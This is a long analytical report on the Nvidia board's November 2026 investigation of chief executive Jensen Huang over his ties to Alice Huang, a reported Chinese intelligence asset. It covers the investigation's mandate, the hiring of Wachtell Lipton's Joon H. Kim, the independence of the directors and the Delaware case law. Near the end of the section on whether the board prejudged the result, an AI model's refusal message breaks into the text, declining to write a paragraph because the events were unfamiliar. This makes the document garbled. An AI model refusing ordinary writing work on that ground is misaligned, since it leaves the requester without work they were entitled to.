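# The Nvidia Board's Investigation of Jensen Huang: The Independent Directors, Joon H. Kim and Wachtell Lipton

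## What happened, and what a board investigation is

In November 2026 the board of directors of Nvidia opened an investigation of the company's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had led it for 33 years. Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs the processors inside many of the data centres that train and run AI systems, and it is the most valuable company in the world. The board acted after The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang, a businesswoman he knew well, as a Chinese intelligence asset, meaning someone who supplies a spy service with information. The two are not related. The board described Jensen Huang's part in the story as that of a reported target, and its announcement did not accuse him of working for China or breaking any law.

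A chip buyer's loyalties matter in Washington because U.S. export controls limit which chips companies may sell to which countries and buyers. The Biden and Trump administrations both restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials particularly worry about diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes controlled chips on to a forbidden one. Huang had a say in these rules as well as in Nvidia's sales. He sat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Nvidia Investigating Reports that CEO Jensen Huang Was Targeted by Chinese Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026), from ABC News, reports that in January 2026 he persuaded President Trump to clear the way for sales of advanced chips to China, in a deal that gave the U.S. government 25 per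 cent of the profits.

### Megaspeed and the early warnings

The public story began on 9 October 2025, thirteen months before the investigation, when The New York Times published the results of a long inquiry into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that runs data centres in Singapore. According to the article, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), Megaspeed was formed in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments, split off its overseas operation. Megaspeed listed Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen, as its managing director for its first eight months, and she also called herself its chief executive. A former employer's biography of her mentions work as a television reporter for Chinese state media and as a private banker, but the Times could not confirm either job.

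Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion. A Chinese subsidiary could not lawfully have bought the chips, but Nvidia had determined that Megaspeed was Singaporean and so could buy them. Most of the goods came through Aivres, a Californian company that the data firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology group. The U.S. government put Inspur on a trade blacklist in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, so American companies need a special licence to sell to it. Aivres records its sales as an American company, and legal experts told the reporters that it could buy Nvidia chips freely.

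In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Some of the Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes, which worried officials because a company can show boxed equipment to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. Three people familiar with the inspection said officials suspected that some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence. The reporters also found that Megaspeed's data centres appeared to serve customers in China remotely, while the chips stayed in Southeast Asia. That is not necessarily illegal, but it can be if the operator acts on behalf of a Chinese company.

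Nvidia and Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said that company staff had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, including once in the week of publication, and had found no evidence of diversion. He also said that Megaspeed's owner was a company outside China with no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said that it complied with all applicable laws, including export controls. Nvidia had sold the chips, so it had an interest in the answer. Unless its staff matched every chip against the sales records, the visits could have missed chips that had already left the sites.

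The same article described two occasions when Jensen Huang and Alice Huang were together. Parker Schmitt, a technology executive, recalled a night at a Taipei bar in June 2024 when she bet a group of executives that she could bring Huang over, and he promptly appeared. A person close to Nvidia said that Huang had planned to attend anyway. Photographs showed the two leaving a business dinner in Taipei in May 2025. She had left Megaspeed by October 2025, but the reporters could not establish why. From that month, any Nvidia director could read in a national newspaper that the chief executive socialised with a central figure in a suspected diversion case, though none of this is evidence of espionage.

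Four days later Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, including any ties to American chip companies. In his letter, Cotton (2025) called the affair "yet another case of diversion", though officials in the article he relied on had only a suspicion and no proof.

The next warning came from Culper Research (2026), a short seller, which borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and so profits when the price falls. In May 2026 its founder, Christian Lamarco, published a 40-page report on Nvidia's business in China and on Huang's link with Alice Huang. *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026) quotes the description of their ties as "uncomfortably close". Investors paid little attention at first. By the second week of November, the report looked prescient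 and Nvidia's shares had fallen 24 per cent in six months, according to *This trader raised alarm about Nvidia's China entanglements months ago* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In May, there were reasons to be cautious about the report. Culper Research tells readers to assume that it holds a position in any stock it covers, and it relies partly on former employees and others who asked for anonymity. Lamarco has also said that news reports of the pair socialising first drew his interest, so on that point he was partly building on press coverage rather than confirming it independently. Still, a board can assess a short seller's claims better than an investor can, because it can check them against the company's own records.

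### The intelligence report and the board's response

On 29 October 2026 the Times published the story that led to the investigation. According to its opening, quoted by Political Wire in *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), American officials had been examining whether Alice Huang was steering advanced Nvidia chips to China and had concluded that she was an intelligence asset "funneling information to Beijing". The Times reported that officials watching her learned she had developed a close relationship with Jensen Huang, and that Trump was briefed on the findings and took no action. It also put Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years, compared with $2 billion in its earlier article. The figures need not conflict, because the earlier one came from Malaysian import records for a single subsidiary.

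The claim about Alice Huang comes from intelligence officials, whose conclusion a newspaper reported. No court has tested it, and outsiders cannot examine the surveillance behind it. On 30 October Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the reports baseless and slanderous. Jensen Huang disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). She did not respond to the Times in 2025 or to ABC News in October 2026. Megaspeed did not answer ABC either, but it has since said that its current leadership takes the allegations seriously, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Probe Into Jensen Huang After Affair Admission* (2026). This is more guarded than its flat assurance of compliance a year earlier.

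In Nvidia's first reply, a spokesperson told ABC News that Huang "talks with thousands of customer executives every year" and that his dealings with Alice Huang were "not unusual or unexpected". The spokesperson added that the company was confident the government would tell it if anyone posed a threat to American industry, but did not address the intelligence officials' conclusion.

That account lasted about a week. Huang acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with the executive whom the intelligence officials had identified, according to the Times report that the Associated Press relayed on 8 November. By then the Republican leaders of three House committees had asked him to explain his dealings with her, as TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) noted. The relationship had become a company matter for the directors because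 she had been an executive of a large customer, that customer was suspected of diversion, and the company had just told the public that nothing was unusual about the contacts.

Two documents appeared on Sunday 8 November. One was an email from Huang to Nvidia's employees, which the company published as *A Message to Our Company*. He admitted having been unfaithful to his wife, apologised to his family and colleagues, and wrote that he had fallen short of his responsibility to the company. He did not name Alice Huang. He gave no account of events relating to what he called "the national security concerns raised in news reports", but said he supported the board's investigation and promised to cooperate fully.

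The other document was a short statement in which Nvidia's directors announced an independent investigation under a committee of independent directors, with help from outside lawyers. They also expressed confidence in Huang, who remained chief executive for the time being. International Business Times reported that the board opened its inquiry hours after Huang's email. But Huang wrote in that email that the board "has initiated" an investigation, so the directors must have decided before he sent it, whichever text the public read first.

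Two days later, on 10 November, Nvidia announced in a single sentence that the board's independent members had retained Joon H. Kim and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to investigate. Kim had served as acting U.S. Attorney, or chief federal prosecutor, for the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan. Some accounts date the hiring to 11 November, but the press release is dated the 10th.

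### How a board investigates its own chief executive

Shareholders own a public company but don't run it. They elect a board of directors, a small group that meets several times a year, approves the largest decisions and oversees the managers who do the daily work. The board's most important power is over the chief executive, whom it appoints, pays and can dismiss. Its great weakness is that directors get most of their information from management, which they can't rely on when the question is about the chief executive.

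Huang was also a director. If the full board had investigated him, he would have been entitled to attend, see the papers and vote. Boards deal with this by giving the job to a committee, a smaller group of directors with a defined task and some of the full board's powers. Nvidia's investigating committee consists only of independent directors, meaning board members who are not executives of the company and have no ties that its stock exchange's rules treat as disqualifying. A current employee fails that test, and so does someone who has recently earned large consulting fees from the company. The test covers money, employment and family, but not other ties that might make one person reluctant to judge another, such as friendship or long service together.

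Directors have neither the time nor the training to search thousands of emails or question witnesses, so an investigating committee hires lawyers to do it. Most large companies have a legal department, but its head, the general counsel, normally answers to the chief executive. The committee therefore uses independent counsel, an outside law firm that the independent directors hire and that reports to them rather than to management. The lawyers collect documents, interview people and present their findings to the directors, who decide what to do.

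Nvidia had a further reason to hire outside counsel. Bloomberg reported that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, called a senior Commerce Department official in late summer 2025, after Singapore detained Alice Huang, to find out whether the department was involved. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe*, retold the report on the day the directors hired Kim. Such a call may be ordinary work for a company lawyer with a large customer in trouble, but it could make Teter a witness to events the committee may want to examine, and a witness should not run the inquiry.

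Using outsiders also helps the company when the chief executive has done nothing wrong. If Huang's own subordinates cleared him, shareholders and government officials would have little reason to believe them. A clearance from people whose pay and careers do not depend on him is more credible, which benefits him as well as the company. That credibility suffers if the committee is too close to him or the lawyers are asked to investigate too narrow a question.

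Kim, a former prosecutor, now works for a private client rather than the public, and he has none of the government's powers in a criminal investigation. In a criminal case, government agents can obtain search warrants, a grand jury can compel outsiders to testify, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and can lead to prison. Kim can read what is on Nvidia's systems, and the company can discipline employees who refuse to speak to him. He cannot force Alice Huang or Megaspeed to answer, and he has no right to see classified intelligence. His lack of access to intelligence matters more here than in most corporate inquiries because the central claim about Alice Huang came from intelligence agencies.

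A board can go further than a prosecutor in one respect, because it can dismiss someone over conduct that no prosecutor would charge, without meeting any particular standard of proof. Neither having an affair nor being targeted by a spy service is a crime, but a board may still want to know whether its chief executive was candid with it, whether a customer received favours, whether confidential information got out and whether the company's controls worked. The board's conclusion does not bind the authorities, who can pursue their own inquiries at the same time and reach a different one.

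Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. He remains under an investigation that Nvidia's board has promised to complete.

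## Setting the mandate

The investigation's scope depends first on its mandate, which defines the questions the investigators must answer and the powers they have to answer them. A board normally sets the mandate in two private documents, a resolution that creates the committee and an engagement letter that hires its lawyers. Directors usually write both in the first days of an investigation, when they know the least about the matter.

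The most important part of the mandate is the questions it sets. If the directors ask the lawyers only to "look into the reports about the chief executive", the lawyers can stop once they know whether the press was accurate. It is better to ask "Did confidential Nvidia information reach Alice Huang, and through whom?", because anyone who reads the final report can see whether the lawyers answered it. Precise questions also protect the person under investigation from an open-ended search through his life.

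The mandate needs to set start and end dates for the period under investigation. Megaspeed dates from 2023, and the shipments that The New York Times traced ran from June 2024 to June 2025, so a period starting with the first press report in October 2025 would miss them. *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that his relationship with Alice Huang continued after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. A period ending with the last shipment would exclude that overlap, which may matter under the company's conflict-of-interest rules.

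The lawyers also need written authority to collect emails, phones and sales records without permission from the managers who keep them, and the board should instruct employees to cooperate. The committee should control the budget, because whoever approves the invoices can slow the work or end it. The mandate should also name the people who will receive the report. Huang regained his seat on Nvidia's board on 23 November, so a report to the full board would also go to him.

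Finally, lawyers investigating one matter often find another. Unless the committee can widen the inquiry by its own vote, it has to ask the full board, which includes Huang, for permission. Even if the committee has the power to widen the inquiry, it has to use it sparingly, since an inquiry that follows every lead may never finish.

### The three November statements

In the first sentence of the six-sentence statement Nvidia published on 8 November, the directors wrote that they were opening an investigation "in light of recent reporting" that Huang "has been the target of a foreign intelligence effort". They gave their reason for investigating but did not say in that sentence what the lawyers should determine. A spy service can target a person who has done nothing wrong, so the lawyers could establish all the facts about the targeting without judging Huang's own conduct.

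The second sentence gives oversight to the investigating committee but does not name its members or list their powers. In the third, the board says it prioritises U.S. national and economic security, which adds nothing to the mandate and reads like a message to Washington.

The fourth sentence of the statement comes closest to defining the inquiry's scope. The directors wrote that they had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised, but that the inquiry would "examine all available information". A reader can infer that the inquiry would cover whether either had been compromised. CNBC read the statement this way, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Retains Wachtell Lipton for Jensen Huang Inquiry* (2026).

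The phrase "all available information" describes the evidence but doesn't specify which questions the investigation must answer. Lawyers could read every email in the company and still report only on leaks. The word "available" also excludes the classified intelligence on Alice Huang unless the government chooses to share it.

The last two sentences record Huang's promise to cooperate and the board's confidence in "Jensen and his leadership team". The directors also promised updates "as appropriate", which lets them decide what, if anything, to publish.

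On 10 November, in the single sentence announcing Kim's appointment, Nvidia described his task as "a thorough and independent investigation as was announced on Sunday". This carries over the scope of the earlier statement without defining it. But the two statements differ on who the client is and what the lawyers will do. On Sunday a committee was to oversee the work with counsel's help, whereas by Tuesday "the independent members of the NVIDIA Board" had hired counsel to conduct it.

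On 23 November, when Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, the board wrote that it had formed the committee "to investigate" and that the committee had retained counsel "to assist it". This may just be loose drafting, but it matters who the client is, because the client instructs the law firm and receives its advice. Kim's position is more straightforward if he answers to a few directors with a defined task than if his client is every independent director, including any whose own oversight comes into question.

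The statement of 23 November again referred to a foreign intelligence effort and added no new question. It also promised for the first time that the committee's investigation "will proceed to conclusion". Ten days earlier, YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) had pointed out that the company had not disclosed whether the inquiry would continue after Huang's resignation. YAC News is a small campaigning outlet, but the public record supports it on this point.

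The same announcement described a separate export control committee to oversee "trade compliance and national security risks". A reader could reasonably have concluded that one group of directors would examine Huang and another the company's chip exports.

### The notice of 4 December

The Form 8-K that reported Huang's resignation did not mention the investigation, according to YAC News. Nvidia described the investigation in a 4 December notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. markets regulator, that its quarterly report would be late. The company explained that it had found material weaknesses in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go undetected. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, calls the notice the fullest account yet of the board's investigation.

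ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026), an Associated Press story, and the articles by Dina and Gerut describe four subjects:

- whether Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive broke U.S. law or company policies, including the code of conduct and the conflict-of-interest policy;
- whether Huang broke company policies through relationships with Nvidia employees;
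- whether Ajay Puri, formerly Nvidia's head of worldwide field operations, broke company policies through a relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, a server maker and major customer;
- whether there were violations of export controls.

Gerut identifies the Super Micro sales leader as Cenly Chen, who is now married to Puri. Super Micro told Fortune, Gerut's publication, that Chen did not manage its overall relationship with Nvidia or its purchases of Nvidia processors. Nvidia is also re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. The press accounts attribute that review to the company, not the committee, so management may be doing it.

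The December list concerns what Huang and a senior colleague did, whereas on 8 November the directors described what a foreign service had reportedly done to him. The new questions are also easier for a private law firm to answer. Nvidia's policies, as Gerut quotes them, require people to disclose relationships that could create even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Kim can find out whether Huang complied from company records and interviews, without classified intelligence or a view on whether Alice Huang worked for Beijing.

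In the notice, Nvidia told investors that senior management had failed to report their relationships as company policy required. The company has therefore already published a conclusion about disclosure, while the committee is still investigating possible breaches of the same policies. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, who works for Huang, signed the notice. The best description of the mandate available to outsiders thus comes from management, which had to explain a late filing.

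The public now knows the investigation's questions in outline. Huang has also promised to cooperate, and the board has promised to finish. A mandate should also fix the period covered, the lawyers' rights of access, the budget, the recipient of the report and the rule for widening the scope, but Nvidia does not appear to have published these terms. They may all be in the private documents, which boards seldom publish.

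The December notice offers clues to two of the missing terms. Nvidia withdrew its assurance that its financial reporting controls were effective as of 25 January, the date given in Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026), so someone's review must reach back at least that far. Either someone has widened the scope since November, or it was always wider than the directors announced. If someone widened it, it matters whether the committee could do this alone or needed the board's approval. The delayed quarterly report, which Nvidia plans to file within a five-day extension, may contain more details.

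### Five questions tested against the wording

The table lists five questions a shareholder might ask and compares each with the published wording, first as it stood in November and then with the December notice added.

| Question | November statements | With the 4 December notice |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nvidia's secrets leak? | Inside | Inside |
| Were chips diverted through Megaspeed? | Arguably inside | Inside |
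| Did Huang tell the board the truth? | Arguably inside | Arguably inside |
| Did relationships with employees break company rules? | Outside | Inside |
| Did the directors themselves miss warnings? | Outside | Outside |

The only question the directors came close to naming on 8 November was whether secrets had been leaked. ABC News does not list a leak separately among the subjects in the December notice, but nothing suggests that the committee has dropped the question. The notice does cover breaches of the law and company policy, and passing secrets to a customer's executive could be both.

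It is less clear whether the mandate covers diversion. The press reports that prompted the inquiry included the allegation that Alice Huang was steering chips to China, and restricted chips reaching China are a national security matter. But the directors mentioned neither Megaspeed nor exports in November, and they gave trade compliance to the export control committee. The December notice includes export-control violations in the mandate, but this may leave a gap, because Nvidia could have followed every rule while a customer passed its chips on. Gerut quotes Huang's testimony that diversion probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". If the committee asks only whether Nvidia broke the rules, it could clear the company without finding out where the chips went.

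Lawyers investigating whether secrets leaked will almost certainly have to test Huang's account, and they may learn whether he misled the directors. Nobody has publicly asked them to report on that. According to ABC News, he testified on 3 December that he did not disclose the affair to the board. He presumably meant before the press reports, since he had reportedly acknowledged the relationship to the directors by 8 November. Keeping quiet about a relationship is different from answering a director's question falsely, and only the silence clearly falls within the December wording. The directors may also consider the matter closed, because they said on 23 November, after their own meetings with him, that they were satisfied with his candour.

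The November wording cannot fairly be read to cover relationships with employees, since they have no evident connection with a foreign intelligence effort. The board still has a business reason to ask about them. Gerut reports that Huang had an affair with one of his direct reports, and a chief executive normally influences their pay and promotion.

The mandate still does not cover the directors' own conduct. They could have read the Times article in October 2025 and Culper Research's report in May 2026, and shareholders may yet ask a court what they did about such warnings. The closest subject in the notice is the company's complaints hotline. Nvidia disclosed that reports about Puri had not reached the appropriate people, which might explain why directors did not hear of those complaints, but not what they did about warnings in a national newspaper. Directors are badly placed to investigate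 themselves, but they could instruct Kim to establish what the board knew and when, and to include the answer in his report.

### Whether the board prejudged the result

YAC News objected that the directors had vouched for Huang before they hired anyone to examine the facts. The dates support this. The board declared on a Sunday that it had confidence in him and no reason to believe there had been a compromise, and its independent members announced Kim's appointment on the Tuesday. By then, employees who might have to give evidence knew that the board backed a chief executive who was still running the company. Any lawyer who took the job knew which finding would be most comfortable for the client. An adverse finding would also now embarrass the directors more, because they would have to publicly retract their statement.

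"No reason to believe" was a strange phrase because the Times had just reported the intelligence officials' conclusion about Alice Huang. That report did not establish that any information had come from Nvidia, but it was a reason to wonder whether any had, and it was why the board was investigating.

In the board's defence, the directors described what they knew on 8 November and promised an inquiry in the same sentence. They were announcing an investigation of their chief executive the day before the markets opened. If they had said nothing about secrets or national security, investors and customers might have concluded that something had leaked. On this reading, the directors were trying to prevent a panic and made no prediction about the result.

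If that was the aim, it had limited success. Nvidia's shares fell more than 8 per cent at Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Fall More Than 8% After Board Opens Probe* (2026). They closed more than 4 per cent down that day and lost another 6 per cent on Tuesday, according to CNBC figures that EconoTimes cites. Nobody can know how far they would have fallen after a more neutral statement.

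The defence is reasonably convincing for the phrase "no reason to believe", though "no evidence so far" would have been more accurate and just as calming. It is less convincing for the declaration of confidence, which was a judgement on Huang himself. The directors could have reassured investors by writing that he remained in charge and that they had reached no conclusions.

I don't know of any Nvidia board investigation of Jensen Huang, or of any role in one for Joon H. Kim or Wachtell Lipton, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If it happened after my training data ends, I can write the paragraph from the board's announcement and Nvidia's SEC filings if you share them. If the report is fiction, I can write it with an invented company and people.

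## Choosing the directors who oversee the investigation

Much of the mandate is unpublished, so a lot depends on who sits on the investigating committee. Its members can interpret the mandate narrowly or broadly, decide when Kim has done enough work, and choose what to recommend about Huang. Nvidia has promised that all of them are independent directors but has not named them.

YAC News pointed out on 13 November that the members were still anonymous, and no names appear to have come out since. The quarterly report that might have listed them is late. Press accounts of Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December and of the 4 December notice don't identify any members. By contrast, Nvidia named all three members of the export control committee on the day it announced the committee.

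Keeping the directors' names secret can be reasonable because it prevents investors, reporters and officials from lobbying them. But Huang is back on the board and presumably knows who is investigating him, so the secrecy mostly keeps the names from people who might want to check the directors' ties to him.

The best clue to who oversees the investigation comes from the Financial Times. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* that, before the board hired Kim, unnamed people familiar with the inquiry told the newspaper that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, would probably lead it. That was a forecast, and the board has since made another director, Harvey Jones, its first chair.

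### The ten eligible directors

The pool of possible members, at least, is public. Before each annual vote on directors, a U.S. public company sends its shareholders a proxy statement describing the candidates. Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) gives the history, committee seats and shareholdings of nine directors besides Huang. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs, became the tenth on 13 July, after Nvidia (2026) announced her appointment in May.

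Three standing committees did most of the board's detailed work in 2026. The audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, and the compensation committee approves Huang's pay. The nominating and corporate governance committee ("the governance committee") recommends candidates for the board and oversees trade compliance.

| Director | On the board since | Standing committees | Shares, March 2026 | Background and known ties |
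|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Audit, compensation | 30.6 million | Formerly of Sutter Hill Ventures, an early investor in Nvidia |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Audit, governance | 7.0 million | Led Synopsys, a chip-design software company, until 1998 |
| Mark Stevens | 1993 (away 2006–08) | Compensation, governance | 34.1 million | Formerly of Sequoia Capital, an early investor in Nvidia |
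| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Audit (chair) | 2.5 million | Finance chief of Synopsys while Jones led it |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Compensation (chair) | 369,000 | Former head of Pepsi-Cola North America |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Governance (chair) | 185,000 | Senior counsel and former head of the law firm Cooley |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Compensation, governance | 15,000 | Engineering professor at Caltech |
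| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Audit, compensation | 26,000 | Former Eli Lilly executive; her son works at Nvidia |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Audit, governance | 1,800 | Former head of Taco Bell International |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Audit (expected) | Not listed | Formerly of Goldman Sachs |

The share counts include shares held in family trusts but leave out stock that some directors have earned and chosen to receive later. Lora, for example, is owed almost 12,900 more shares.

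The New York Times calculated that the board had 161 years of combined service, as Stanciuc noted. Counting from each director's start date gives the same total for the ten directors other than Huang. Coxe, Jones, Stevens and Seawell account for 126 of those years, and the other six average less than six years each.

The directors' shareholdings divide the same way. In 1993, Sequoia and Sutter Hill led a $2 million investment in Nvidia, and Stevens and Coxe, who worked for the two firms, joined the board. At the closing price on 23 January 2026, Stevens's shares were worth about $6.4 billion and Coxe's about $5.7 billion. The Times valued the combined holdings of Jones and Seawell at $1.86 billion in June. Neal's shares were worth about $35 million in January, and Dabiri's less than $3 million.

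The pool was slightly larger a year earlier. Ellen Ochoa resigned in July 2025, Robert Burgess died that December, and Persis Drell resigned in January 2026. Only Nora Johnson has joined since.

### Nasdaq's checklist

Nvidia's shares trade on Nasdaq, and most of Nasdaq's test of independence is a checklist. A director fails if, in the past three years, the company has employed the director or a close relative has been one of its executive officers. A director also fails if he or she has received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, apart from board fees. Partners and executives of businesses that exchange large payments with the company also fail.

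Under these rules, a relative's pay doesn't count if the relative is an ordinary employee, so Shah can qualify even though Nvidia paid her son about $265,000 in its last financial year. Nasdaq also does not regard owning stock as a bar to independence, so a director can qualify whether he or she has $300,000 or $6 billion in the company.

The board must then judge for itself whether a director has any relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Nvidia told shareholders in May that every director except Huang had met this standard. Nora Johnson had not yet joined, but Nasdaq reserves audit committee seats for independent directors, so the board evidently expected her to meet it too.

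This finding is a limited guide to the investigation because the directors made it about themselves and their colleagues, months before anyone asked them to investigate Huang. Shareholders learn from it that the directors have no disqualifying ties to the company, which is enough for routine work such as approving the accounts, but they learn little about whether Coxe could recommend dismissing a man he has worked with for 33 years.

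The board promised to use only independent directors, which excludes Huang but allows any of the other ten to serve on the investigating committee.

### What Delaware judges ask

Nvidia is a Delaware corporation. When a director's independence matters in a lawsuit, a Delaware judge asks whether that director could decide impartially about a particular person on a particular matter. So a director might be independent for a decision about a factory but not for one about an old friend.

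Most of the law comes from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or executives on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board can respond by creating a special litigation committee, a group of directors who investigate the claims and may ask the court to dismiss the case.

Oracle shareholders accused the company's founder, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares while they knew that disappointing results were coming. The board chose two Stanford professors who had joined it after the sales to investigate. They and their lawyers interviewed 70 people, wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages and concluded that the company should drop the case.

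In *In re Oracle* (2003), Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to let a committee of two Stanford professors end a shareholder lawsuit that accused Larry Ellison and other Oracle directors of insider trading. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the committee members. Another was a prominent donor to the university, and Ellison had given it money and talked of giving much more. The committee members had tenure, so the accused directors couldn't threaten their jobs. But Strine reasoned that people care about more than money, and that a professor may find it hard to accuse a colleague or a benefactor of his university of insider trading.

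The committee had to prove its own independence, and Strine still had doubts, though he did not find that the two professors had acted in bad faith. He later ruled in Ellison's favour on the merits, so they may well have been right about the trades. Their investigation was thorough, but it failed in its purpose because the board had picked people whose independence an outsider had reason to doubt.

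The Delaware Supreme Court set a harder test for shareholders in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004). A shareholder of Martha Stewart's media company sued Stewart over the harm her sale of shares in another company had caused the business. A shareholder must normally ask the board to bring such a case, unless too many directors cannot consider the request impartially. The plaintiff argued that some directors were Stewart's friends. One had attended a wedding reception with her, and a magazine had written about their friendship.

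The court held that this was not enough. Directors often know each other socially, and judges presume they can still do their job. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder has to allege facts suggesting that the director would sooner risk her own reputation than her relationship with the person under suspicion.

In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the same court found facts of that kind. Shareholders of the games company Zynga had sued its founder, Mark Pincus, and others who sold shares before the price fell. One director and her husband co-owned a private aeroplane with Pincus. Strine, by then chief justice, wrote for the majority that sharing such an unusual and expensive asset suggested a very close friendship.

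The court also doubted the independence of two other Zynga directors, partly because Zynga's own board had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Failing Nasdaq's test is therefore strong evidence in Delaware that a director is not independent. Passing it helps, but a judge can still consider friendships and other ties that the test doesn't cover.

The two sets of cases differ mainly in which side had the burden on independence. In *Beam* and *Sandys*, the courts presumed that the directors were independent, and the shareholders had to give reasons to doubt it. The committee in *Oracle* had to prove its own independence, because it was asking a court to trust its judgement and end someone else's lawsuit.

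Nvidia's board created the investigating committee to find facts. It is not a special litigation committee, so no judge has to approve its membership and its report can't end a lawsuit. Lin (2026) notes in *‘Stay, with less’* that Nvidia and Huang also face a proposed class action. Shareholders in a class action sue for their own losses, so no committee of directors could dismiss the case.

If a shareholder later brings a derivative suit over Huang's conduct, the board might turn the investigating committee into a special litigation committee or appoint some of its members to a new one. Those directors would then have to prove their independence to a judge, who could review anything they had written or said about Huang since 8 November.

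Delaware's legislature changed the law in March 2025, mostly to protect deals in which a director, an executive or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Under the amendments, a listed company's director is more strongly presumed to be disinterested in a transaction if the board has found that he or she meets the exchange's independence test. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. This moves the Delaware test closer to Nasdaq's, but only where the amendments apply.

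They probably matter little to the investigation itself, because it is not a deal between Nvidia and Huang. They could matter more to his reinstatement, especially if it came with new terms of employment, and the company's lawyers would no doubt cite them in any wider dispute about independence. The legislature also narrowed the records that shareholders can demand from a company. Shareholders with a proper reason can still request board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, which might show how the board chose the committee.

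### How Nvidia's directors fare

A shareholder who had to overcome the presumption that directors are independent would probably struggle to do so for most of this board. Delaware judges do not usually treat long service together, or a large holding of the company's stock, as proof that a director can't act independently. The public record on Nvidia's directors shows nothing like the jointly owned aeroplane in the Zynga case.

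Huang also has little formal power over the directors' seats. He held 3.58 per cent of the shares in March, less than half of BlackRock's stake. EconoTimes' *Nvidia board faces governance questions, Yale fellow says* (2026) reports that Gautam Mukunda, an executive fellow at the Yale School of Management, has pointed out that Huang has no special voting shares. Martha Stewart, by comparison, controlled about 94 per cent of the votes in her company.

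If the directors had to prove their independence, as Oracle's committee did, several would have a much harder time. Coxe, Jones and Stevens have known Huang in business since the year he founded the company, and they made most of their money from Nvidia under his management. Seawell joined four years later. He was also finance chief of Synopsys while Jones led it, so the two men would bring less diverse views to a committee than two unconnected directors would.

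Neal is a more difficult case. He joined the board in 2019 and has a comparatively small stake. As a trial lawyer, he has advised boards and special committees and helped clients handle internal and government investigations, which makes him the most qualified of the ten to run this one. As lead independent director, he can also call meetings without Huang.

However, YAC News reports that Cooley incorporated Nvidia in 1993 and that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was a partner there for 20 years. Neal joined Cooley in 1995, ran it from 2001 to 2008 and is still its senior counsel. Teter's reported call to the Commerce Department about Alice Huang could make him a witness. If Neal leads the committee, he may have to judge a former colleague's evidence. It would also help to know how much Nvidia now pays Cooley, if anything.

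Neal's job as lead independent director would also make it awkward for him to oversee the investigation. He works with Huang on the agendas for board meetings and is the main link between Huang and the independent directors on sensitive subjects. A board ordinarily needs someone to do this, and anyone who does it well will have a good relationship with the chief executive.

Shah's son works for Nvidia. The company states that he is not an executive officer and that she had no part in setting his pay, but Huang runs the company, and many parents in her place would hesitate to investigate him. The board has nine other directors to choose from, so it doesn't need to appoint her, though a judge might well let her serve if nobody else were available.

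Strine's reasoning about Stanford suggests another check. Huang's family foundation has donated $108.3 million of computing time to universities and other research institutes, which the proxy statement does not name. Before appointing Dabiri, the board should have asked whether Caltech was among them. The same question applies to Stevens and Nora Johnson, who are both trustees of the University of Southern California. There is no public sign of a problem in either case, and one donation would prove little. But connections of this sort led Strine to reject Oracle's committee after it had finished its work.

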